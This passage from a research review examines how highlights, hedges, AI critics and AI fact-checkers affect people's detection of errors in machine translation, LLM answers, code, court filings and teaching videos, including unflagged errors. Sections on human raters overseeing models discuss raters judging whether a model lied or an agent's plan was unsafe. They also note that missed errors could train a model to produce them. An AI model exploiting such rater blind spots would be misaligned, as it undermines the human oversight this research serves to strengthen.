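- "oracle" highlights, on text that at least two of three other translators had changed
- highlights from a model trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights on text where the translation system itself was uncertain

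The researchers first measured each translator's speed, then assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator per language to each condition. Another 12 professionals later judged a sample of the results.

The study reports how much text the translators changed, both inside the highlights and overall. It gives P(E|H), the share of highlighted characters that translators edited, and the ratio Λ_E, which is that share divided by the share they edited outside the highlights. The edit rate in unhighlighted text is therefore

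P(E | no highlight) = P(E|H) / Λ_E

For Dutch translators with oracle highlights, this is 0.26 / 4.33, or 6 per cent. To interpret that figure, one needs to know how much of the same text translators would have edited anyway. Sarti and colleagues provide this by laying each set of highlights over the edits of the translators who saw none. These "projected" values give 0.28 / 2.55, or 11 per cent. The same division gives the last two columns below:

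| Language and highlights | Highlighted text edited by translators who saw no highlights | Highlighted text edited by those who saw them | Other text edited by translators who saw no highlights | Other text edited by those who saw them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, oracle | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Dutch, trained model | 28% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Italian, oracle | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
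| Italian, trained model | 14% | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |

The Dutch translators resemble the lease reviewer. Those with highlights edited the highlighted text about as much as colleagues who had none, but edited the rest a third to a half less. Italian translators with highlights edited about twice as much of the highlighted text as colleagues without them, and two and a half to three and a half times as much of the rest, as if the highlights had made them suspicious of the whole translation. Both patterns hold for medical abstracts and for social media posts.

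Sarti and colleagues report that the difference between the languages was consistent across translators, and suggest that cultural factors may play a part. A simpler explanation is that each condition had only three translators. The three comparisons for each language use the same three people as the baseline, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The baselines also differ far more than the groups with highlights do. Without highlights, the Dutch translators edited 14 per cent of all text and the Italians 5 per cent.

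One person accounts for much of the Dutch baseline. Among the translators who worked without highlights, the one of average speed edited 32 per cent of the text in the social media posts, while the fast one edited 7 per cent and the slow one 18 per cent. Without the translator of average speed, the Dutch baseline for these posts would be about 12 per cent, nearly the same as the 10 to 13 per cent that translators with highlights edited. The apparent neglect of unhighlighted text in Dutch may therefore mostly reflect one translator's unusually heavy editing.

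Edits are also not the same as corrected errors. A translator may change a phrase that was already fine, or replace one mistake with another. In the sample that other professionals judged, the number of errors left did not follow the amount of editing:

| Highlights | Italian text edited | Errors left in Italian | Dutch text edited | Errors left in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected machine translation | – | 150 | – | 134 |
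| None | 5% | 98 | 14% | 101 |
| Oracle | 12% | 44 | 10% | 120 |
| Trained model | 16% | 99 | 9% | 134 |
| Uncertainty | 13% | 119 | 11% | 84 |

The error counts are averages per translator. Italian translators with uncertainty highlights edited more than twice as much as those without highlights and left more errors, including 42 major ones compared with 19. Dutch translators with the same kind of highlights edited less than those without and left fewer errors. Only the Italian oracle group, whose highlights came from human translators, did much better than its baseline. The totals combine errors in highlighted and unhighlighted text, so they don't show what share of the errors in unhighlighted text translators caught.

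The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. Translators without highlights changed 44 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent in the oracle group and 60 per cent in each of the other two highlighted groups. The uncertainty highlights covered all the planted errors, while the other two kinds covered about two thirds.

The trained model missed some of these errors, which allows a small test of whether translators neglect errors that aren't highlighted. The model highlighted six of the 13 errors in both languages. Translators who saw its highlights changed 78 per cent of those six, compared with 61 per cent for translators without highlights. For the three errors it missed in both languages, the rates were 36 per cent with highlights and 39 per cent without. These figures suggest that the highlights helped translators correct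 the marked errors and did almost no harm to their correction of the unmarked ones. But each condition had only six translators, so the comparison for missed errors rests on 18 chances to correct an error in each group.

The average also combines opposite results for individual errors. The researchers had added something to one passage that was not in the original, and the trained model did not highlight it. All six translators without highlights corrected the passage, but only three of the six with the model's highlights did. The model also missed two wrong acronyms in both languages, but the translators with highlights did better on these than those without. One of the two was in the same segment as another wrong acronym that the model had highlighted in Italian, so a highlight may sometimes help people notice an error beside it.

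Translators did not always correct highlighted errors either. In one medical abstract, the researchers deleted a negation, so that "no significant differences" became "significant differences". The trained model highlighted the error in both languages, but only half of the translators who saw its highlights corrected it, the same share as among those who saw none.

Most of the translators said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for the planted errors suggest that the highlights did help with some. Several translators found the highlights distracting because so many were wrong, and some said that the missed errors had led them to disregard the highlights and check every sentence. Dixon's students did the same when they knew that their aid missed a lot, and this may be one reason why the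 results for the planted errors show so little neglect overall. The translators could discover the misses because they read the original and the translation side by side and had the skill to recognise unmarked errors.

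## Highlighted errors in language model answers

The translators could compare every sentence with the original. People who ask a language model a question often have only the answer, so a highlight may be their only hint that part of it is wrong. Since 2023, researchers have tested highlights and verbal warnings on car measurements, computer code, company profiles and medical answers. Most of these studies measured how people handled the marked errors, or whether they liked the marks. Very few looked separately at unmarked errors.

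### Marks based on the model's confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. The simplest flagger marks low-probability tokens. It doesn't need a second model or a source to compare the answer with.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested highlighting in AI answers on people choosing between cars. In their first experiment, which had no highlighting, 90 people compared pairs of SUVs to find the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used ordinary web search and others used a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For the last pair, the model tended to give one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, and nobody who received a wrong answer asked the tool again. On that pair, 47 per cent of the people using the AI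 tool chose the right car, compared with 93 per cent of those using web search.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool to compare three pairs of cars. One group saw plain text. Another saw a red highlight on any measurement whose token had a probability of 50 per cent or less, and a third group also saw green on the other measurements. On the last pair, which was again the difficult one, 26 per cent of people chose correctly with plain text, 53 per cent with red marks and 58 per cent with red and green. Guessing between two cars would have scored 50 per cent, so the marks mainly stopped the model's output from misleading people.

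The improvement came from follow-up queries. In the plain-text group, 19 people began the second and third tasks by asking the model for the whole comparison at once. Only two of them made a useful follow-up query in either task, and all 19 got the third task wrong. In the two groups with marks, 24 people began the second task this way and made 5 useful follow-up queries. In the third task, where the first answer was often wrong, 31 people began this way and made 15 such queries. The marks therefore prompted checks mostly where they were needed, though about half of those 31 people still didn't check.

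However, the researchers had arranged for the errors to appear as low confidence. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. The model mostly repeated these measurements with high confidence, but without them it often produced wrong numbers with low confidence, which appeared in red. The experiment shows what people do when a flagger catches most of the errors, but not what they do when the model gives a wrong number with high confidence, which would have been unmarked in one group and green in the other.

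Because of the same arrangement, a follow-up query usually returned the right measurements, though in ordinary use, someone who asks the same model again may get the same wrong number. The marks also depended on only part of each number. For a measurement such as 47.2, the tool used the probability of "47", so an error after the decimal point would not have affected the colour.

This experiment used GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities. Current models make far fewer simple factual errors, so their users would see fewer red marks that correctly flagged an error, and might respond to the marks differently.

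Token probabilities were much less useful in a study of computer code. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three short problems, each with a faulty solution from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Each programmer had no highlights on one problem, highlights on low-probability tokens on another, and highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to change on the third. They had ten minutes for each problem. The table gives averages:

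| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Minutes spent | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens that programmers changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

The differences in test results could be due to chance. Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on predicted edits than with highlights on low-probability text, which were no better than no highlights.

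A low probability often means there are several good ways to continue. A new variable, for example, can have many acceptable names, so each has a fairly low probability. In one problem, the low-probability highlights fell on ordinary, correct code such as "if" and "return". In another, they missed obvious mistakes, including a keyword that does not exist in the programming language.

The predicted edits came from nine other programmers who had already corrected the same three solutions, with six programmers working on each. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. Because the highlights were based on actual corrections to the same code, the study shows how useful very good highlights could be. A tool working on new code would probably do worse.

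### Errors without a mark

Real error-flagging tools miss some errors. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of tools that look for unsupported statements, one detector marked all or part of 75 per cent of the passages that people had labelled as errors. However, many of the passages it seemed to miss had been labelled as errors by mistake.

The code study does not show whether highlights lead people to neglect the rest of the code. When the highlights showed predicted edits, programmers changed 13 per cent of the unhighlighted tokens. Without highlights, they changed 21 per cent of tokens, but that figure covers all tokens, including the faulty ones that the other version highlighted. The averages imply that the highlights covered about 23 per cent of the code. If programmers without highlights changed two thirds of those faulty tokens, as the earlier group did, they changed only about 7 per cent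 of the rest, and the highlights did not reduce editing elsewhere. If they changed fewer than about half of the faulty tokens, which is possible because they had little time, the highlights did reduce it.

In one of the three problems, the solution added an unwanted "0" to every result, and the predicted-edit version highlighted only that "0". Deleting it made the code pass every test the programmers could run, but the code still failed in one unusual case that the tests did not cover. A programmer who fixed the highlighted mistake and saw every test pass would have had little reason to look further. The study's accuracy score used the same tests, so it did not reflect the remaining, unflagged error.

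An experiment at the consulting firm Accenture came closer to measuring neglect, because the researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked. According to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024), 140 of the firm's research professionals had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles from ChatGPT drafts, and they could look up any source.

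MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the marks. Orange meant that a statement might be untrue. Blue text below the draft listed material from the prompt that the draft had left out. Purple marked text that matched the prompt and information in databases or public sources, so it was probably correct. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a control group saw none:

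| Result | No marks | Wrong and missing | Correct, wrong and missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions that people caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

The control group also missed more errors than the groups with marks, 31 per cent more in the first summary and 10 per cent more in the second. These are relative figures, and the article does not give the number or share of errors that each group caught. The 31 per cent difference could mean, for example, that the control group missed about 26 per cent of the errors and the groups with marks missed 20 per cent, or that they missed about 79 and 60 per cent.

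The article also doesn't report results for the unmarked errors separately, so a larger gain on the marked errors could have offset a loss on the unmarked ones.

The results for omissions are easier to interpret. Highlights can mark only words that are present, so highlighting the lease answer cannot show that it should also have mentioned the tenant's deposit. The Accenture tool had to list missing material separately. Without that list, people caught only about one omission in six, even though they could see the prompt.

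The most direct test of neglect used warnings in words instead of colours. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw an AI answer to each question, and half of the answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw hedges in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but". People could check the answers on the internet. These are the estimated shares of questions that people answered correctly:

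| AI answer | No hedges on any answer | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | – | 52% | 48% |
| Wrong, no hedge | 33% | 44% | 33% |
| Right, with a hedge | – | 89% | 83% |
| Right, no hedge | 89% | 92% | 95% |

The second row is the unflagged catch rate for whole answers. It didn't fall in either group that saw hedges, and may have risen in the group that saw first-person hedges. The researchers chose at random which answers had a hedge, so the unhedged errors were not especially hard to catch. The two groups that saw hedges also reported searching the internet for unhedged answers 23 and 19 per cent of the time, about as often as the group that saw no hedges (19 per cent). These results show no sign that warnings on some answers made people neglect the others.

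However, this result may not apply to a useful flagger. Right and wrong answers were equally likely to have a hedge, with recall and the false alarm rate both about 50 per cent if hedges are treated as error flags. People therefore had no good reason to trust the unhedged answers more.

The first-person hedges may also have made people doubt the whole system. Those who saw them rated their willingness to use it at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 in the control group. But one participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, they assumed it was correct most of the time. The accuracy figures come from an exploratory analysis, and Kim and colleagues did not test the difference between 33 and 44 per cent for statistical significance.

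On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its hedged answers still did worse than people without AI, who answered 65 per cent of the same questions correctly.

### Marks that make an answer look right

Some highlights show where an answer has support rather than where it may be wrong. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to prompt a model to highlight the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them, so a reader can match each fact to a step in the reasoning.

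Sixty-three students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right. Each saw ten answers and had up to two minutes for each one. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers with the highlights removed:

| Measure | No highlights | Supporting facts highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that students accepted | 79% | 84% |
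| Wrong answers that students caught | 72% | 55% |
| Seconds per answer | 62 | 47 |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points on right answers and fell by 17 on wrong ones. At these rates, the highlights improve overall accuracy only if more than about three quarters of the model's answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the highlights would still help on real sets of questions, where models are usually right, but overall accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

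In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, while the threshold for calling an answer wrong (c) rose from about 0.1 to 0.4. The students seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and more reluctant to reject an answer.

A model may use a highlighted fact from the question in a faulty calculation. The highlight correctly shows where the fact came from, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning is right. In the lease example, a tool might highlight the tenant's name and the lease date in sentence six because both match the document. A reviewer could take this as support for the whole sentence, including the wrong notice period.

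Accenture's purple marks could have had a similar effect, since they also showed a match with known information, but the published results show little sign of it. The group with purple marks took much longer than the control group, so the marks did not lead to hurried checking overall, though the extra time may have gone into working out what the colours meant. That group caught 48 per cent of omissions, compared with 54 per cent for the group with only orange and blue marks, but the article does not report whether the difference was significant. Without a count of the errors in purple text, the experiment cannot show whether "likely correct" marks reduced checking there.

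Purple marks should also have made uncoloured text look less reliable, as the "TRUE" stamps did for unstamped headlines. People in the three-colour group might therefore have been more suspicious of the planted errors. Separate scores for those errors would also have shown whether they were.

Colouring every phrase is another way to avoid leaving readers unsure what unmarked text means. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, showed 208 IBM employees an AI answer beside a source text and asked them to rate several designs. One coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green, and another highlighted only low-scoring parts. Participants preferred the fully coloured version and trusted the AI system more with it than with plain text. Average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first experiment and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second.

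Highlighting only the doubtful phrases also raised trust, to 3.22 and 3.38, so the rise after colouring every phrase doesn't show that full colouring causes excess trust. About half the information in the first experiment's answer was wrong, and most people had noticed the inaccuracy before they saw any colours. They may have trusted the system more because it seemed able to point out its own mistakes. The few who had thought the answer accurate trusted it less after seeing the scores. Do and colleagues suggest the scores may bring trust closer to the right level, but extreme first ratings also tend to move towards the average when people rate something again.

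The employees did not have to find errors, and the researchers calculated the scores from known differences between the answer and a correct text. The study therefore shows which designs people like when the scores are accurate. A real tool that coloured a confident mistake green would falsely reassure the reader, which may be worse than leaving the mistake uncoloured.

Marks can also lead people to check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with help from a language model that displayed its uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more overall. Marks on the relations stated in the answer did not increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links, made fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. Both the relation-level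 marks and a single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

The fall in clicks and searches is the clearest sign in these studies that uncertainty marks can reduce independent checking. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided links to sources. Explanations without sources made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Readers who study the marks instead of opening the links may therefore lose some of the protection that sources appear to give, unless the marks are good enough to replace a search.

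People may not notice how marks affect them. The Accenture groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for, although the groups with marks had missed fewer of them. Chakraborty concludes that participants overestimated their ability to find errors, but the survey answers alone don't establish that, because participants were not asked how many errors they thought they had found.

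### How much direct evidence there is

The studies differ in what they measured:

| Study | Marks | Main results | Did it measure unflagged errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Confidence in car measurements | Correct choices and follow-up queries | No, the errors mostly had red marks |
| Accenture, in MIT Sloan Management Review | Likely correct, wrong and missing content | Errors and omissions caught, time | It planted some, but the article gives no separate score |
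| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Code tokens that might need changing | Tests passed, time, edits | Only edits to unmarked code, not errors caught there |
| Do and colleagues | Factual accuracy of words or phrases | Trust, ease of checking, preference | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Facts that support the reasoning | Right and wrong answers identified, time | Wrong answers as a whole, but the marks were not error flags |
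| Kim and colleagues (2024) | Hedges on whole answers | Correct answers, agreement, checking | Yes, for whole answers |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Uncertainty at three levels of detail | Agreement, checking, confidence | Its main findings include no separate score |

None of these studies reports how often people catch the unflagged errors in a partly highlighted answer compared with an answer that has no highlights. Kim and colleagues come closest, and they found no neglect, but their hedges were uninformative and applied to whole answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that people caught a much smaller share of wrong answers with highlights, but those highlights marked support for the answer.

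*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty in parts of an answer, warns that users may think someone has checked the unhighlighted text. It adds that the danger is greatest when a model confidently repeats the same false statement, because the method then gives that statement a low uncertainty score. This prediction is reasonable given the headline and simulator experiments, but it is not a measurement of what readers do.

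The best direct evidence about unmarked errors in text still comes from the small 2008 experiment with speech transcripts. The size of the effect is unknown for language model answers. The Accenture researchers could help estimate it without a new experiment by publishing how many of the planted, unmarked errors each group caught.

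## Human raters helped by an AI checker

AI developers pay people to rate their models' answers, then use the ratings to train and test the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters compare several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones the raters prefer. If raters keep missing a certain kind of error, the training may reward the model for making it.

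As ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became harder for raters to spot, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). One remedy is to give raters an AI critic, which comments on suspected faults, or an AI fact-checker, which gives a verdict on each statement. Unlike most of the highlighting experiments, several studies of these tools report how well people do on the items that the AI gets wrong.

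### CriticGPT

An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It quotes suspect passages and comments on each one, making about four comments per answer.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT by paying programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. The programmers had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT still caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When ChatGPT had made the bugs itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

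CriticGPT also invented bugs, far more often than people did. Reviewers who worked with it wrote more complete critiques than unaided reviewers. They reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but more than unaided reviewers did. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about an invented bug, which is a commission error.

The reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already in the form. They often kept or deleted these comments, but less often added their own. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so their main contribution was to remove false complaints. This pattern is consistent with reviewers neglecting the code that CriticGPT had not criticised, but does not prove that they did. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often unaided reviewers caught the bugs that CriticGPT missed, and unaided reviewers wrote fewer comments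 overall.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some raters may also have believed a fault that CriticGPT had invented.

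An early critic did not significantly help raters on difficult competition problems. The raters had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either, and the critic was no better than they were at finding the bugs. Current models are far better programmers than GPT-4 was, so these results are a poor guide to how many bugs a critic would miss today.

### How silence and verdicts differ from a missing flag

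When a critic doesn't comment on a passage, the lack of a comment is as ambiguous as a missing flag, and its meaning also depends on how the critic was trained. The basic version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so the lack of a comment was weak evidence that those errors were absent. The researchers could make it produce longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. They did not know which balance between the two would produce the best ratings.

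Like a green highlight, a verdict of "accurate" is more explicit than a missing flag, so a wrong one could reassure a rater more. But it does not draw attention to a different passage. The rater still has to judge the sentence it labels, so a wrong verdict is more likely to persuade them than to stop them looking.

In the lease example, suppose a fact-checker labels sentence six "accurate" and the reviewer agrees without opening the lease. The tenant gets the same wrong notice period as before, but the reviewer has now followed wrong advice, which makes this a commission error.

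A fact-checker can also make the opposite mistake, a false flag, by calling a correct sentence inaccurate. Most of the studies below combine missed errors and false flags when they report accuracy "where the AI was wrong", so their results are only indirect evidence about unflagged errors.

### Verdicts and evidence in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had trained fact-checkers judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users was accurate. The researchers then built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

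The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that produced this verdict as the AI's confidence. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 24 of 40 valid runs, the confidence was 60 per cent.

The AI judged 87.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly. Raters recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the human majority was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. Using human ratings for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences.

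They next tested whether the AI could help people with these difficult sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help. Eight groups each saw a different selection of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two complete analyses that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone who had help also read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

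These are the shares of the 280 sentences that individual raters judged correctly in three of the groups:

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent can be calculated from the other figures in its row. Seeing the verdict and reasoning helped people most when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent this. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had no statistically significant effect in those cases, but the result was close to the usual threshold, so it does not show that verdicts alone are safe.

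Search results and evidence without a verdict were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They improved accuracy where the AI was right and did not reduce it where the AI was wrong. One reason may be that the AI sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence, and these raters saw the evidence but not the conclusion. Neither search results without selected quotations nor the opposing analyses made a significant difference.

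On these figures, showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning works better than showing them evidence alone only if the AI is right about more than roughly three quarters of the sentences. The AI's accuracy was well below that on the sentences that most needed a human. Every form of help also made raters slower. In additional groups offered a bonus for accuracy, raters who saw verdicts and reasoning still did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong.

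In a larger round, the majority vote of raters who saw evidence was correct for 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences. Combining their ratings with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent, the best result in the study. But people from the earlier rounds could take part, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A later round supports that explanation. By then, unaided raters judged 74.1 per cent of the difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3 per cent, and showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, scored 70.0 per cent, significantly worse than those with no help. Practised raters had more to lose by deferring to an AI that was right on about 60 per cent of these sentences, just as stronger writers lost more by relying on Word's spelling and grammar checker.

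### Tests on a wider range of questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues extended this work to science questions, long documents and deception detection in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026). They tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence in its answer.

In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Unlike the verdicts in the fact-checking study, the suggestions did not make people less accurate when the model was wrong, perhaps because a second answer reminded them that the first might be wrong. People still tended to choose the first suggestion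 when the second was correct.

In the other method, the model divided a question into smaller ones, people answered those on which its confidence was low, and the model combined the answers. The majority of unaided raters had been right on nine of the 17 questions about deception, but this method got none right. The smaller questions covered the surface content of the conversations, such as gardening advice, rather than whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously. A tool that checks only facts would also leave such behavior unflagged.

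*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test of both methods. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was safe. In one method, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons. The researchers put these in random order and hid the model's confidence, to discourage raters from simply accepting its top answer. In the other method, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, and raters could change those answers.

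These are the shares of questions on which the most common human answer was correct:

| Questions | No help | Suggested answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on the questions the model got right (by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini) but corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's suggestions, the gains elsewhere did not make up for this loss.

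Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. They also classified questions by the answers the models gave on their own, which were not always the ones raters saw. For two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. On one of those sets, Sonnet's suggestions lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points, and much of that drop may be due to poor advice.

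The results for AI agents' plans come closest to measuring missed errors. In one set, raters recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so help seems to have made them more likely to call a plan safe.

Showing alternatives did little to prevent errors. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on questions about lying and 16 per cent on a test of which reply people would prefer. Gemini's method was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on questions about different cultures Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, so raters spent most of their effort reviewing its answers.

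### Court cases and teaching videos

Two other studies from 2026 had more encouraging results. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases. If the person sued doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company that owns the debt, but staff must first check that the company's papers meet a list of legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case. Of 188 cases where the court had granted such a judgment, the researchers found that 4 per cent had defects that should have ruled it out.

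The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, finds the relevant pages and extracts quotations. It checks that each quotation appears in the file, then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" for each requirement. A reviewer can follow a citation to the highlighted passage in the original document.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 26 per cent less time. The largest effect was on the requirement about the balance owed, where errors fell by 62 per cent.

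The students also had to find defects, and the published recall rates give these counts:

| Requirement | Defects | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and legal time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
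| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

There is no sign here that the assistant made students miss more defects overall, but most of the improvement came from one requirement, and the numbers are small. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which could have counted against the slower, unaided group. This probably made little difference, since unaided students averaged just under six minutes per case.

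The recall figures combine the defects that the assistant pointed out with those it missed, but Worledge and colleagues also examined its wrong recommendations separately. Students with the assistant caught most of these, though unaided students tended to judge the same requirements correctly slightly more often. The assistant therefore caused some overreliance here too, but the benefit of its correct recommendations was larger.

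Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested whether experts notice when an AI scores teaching videos wrongly. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. For each quality, they then saw the AI's score and reasons, said how far they agreed and could revise their own score. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these errors.

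Nine of the planted scores were too generous. These false positives resemble missing flags, because a high score suggests that nothing is seriously wrong. Experts caught them 51 per cent of the time, where catching an error means rating agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught the 17 scores that were too harsh 40 per cent of the time, and objected to 10 per cent of the scores that were about right. They caught larger errors more often, with 29 per cent caught at two points out and 55 per cent at four points out.

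Experts therefore left half of the false praise unchallenged, even though their instructions were to verify the scores and not copy them. The researchers had also kept only planted errors that a viewer could recognise from the video, so experts might catch fewer errors in ordinary use. Still, the planted scores did little damage to the final ratings. Experts revised only 21 per cent of their ratings on the affected items, and 17 per cent of those revisions moved towards the planted score.

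The experts' own scores also became more accurate on the items without planted errors, with the average error falling from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But everyone saw the AI's scores in the second round, so rating the videos again may have helped as much as the AI did. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. In at least one case, the AI pointed out an error that all 12 experts had accepted. A biology video had placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division.

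### What may separate the good results from the bad

The accuracy of the AI explains much of the difference. The court assistant was right about 93 per cent of the time, averaged over the requirements, whereas the fact-checker was right on only 60.5 per cent of its difficult sentences. If the fact-checking raters had worked with an AI as accurate as the court's, and had responded to right and wrong verdicts as they did in the experiment, seeing the AI's verdicts and reasoning would have raised their overall accuracy from about 71 to 83 per cent. They would still have done far worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

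Sending people only the items on which the AI is unsure therefore also changes the kind of help they need. It makes good use of human judgment, but it removes most of the cases in which following the AI would have been safe. As a result, verdicts that help across a whole set of answers may do net harm, in the sense defined earlier, on the items people review.

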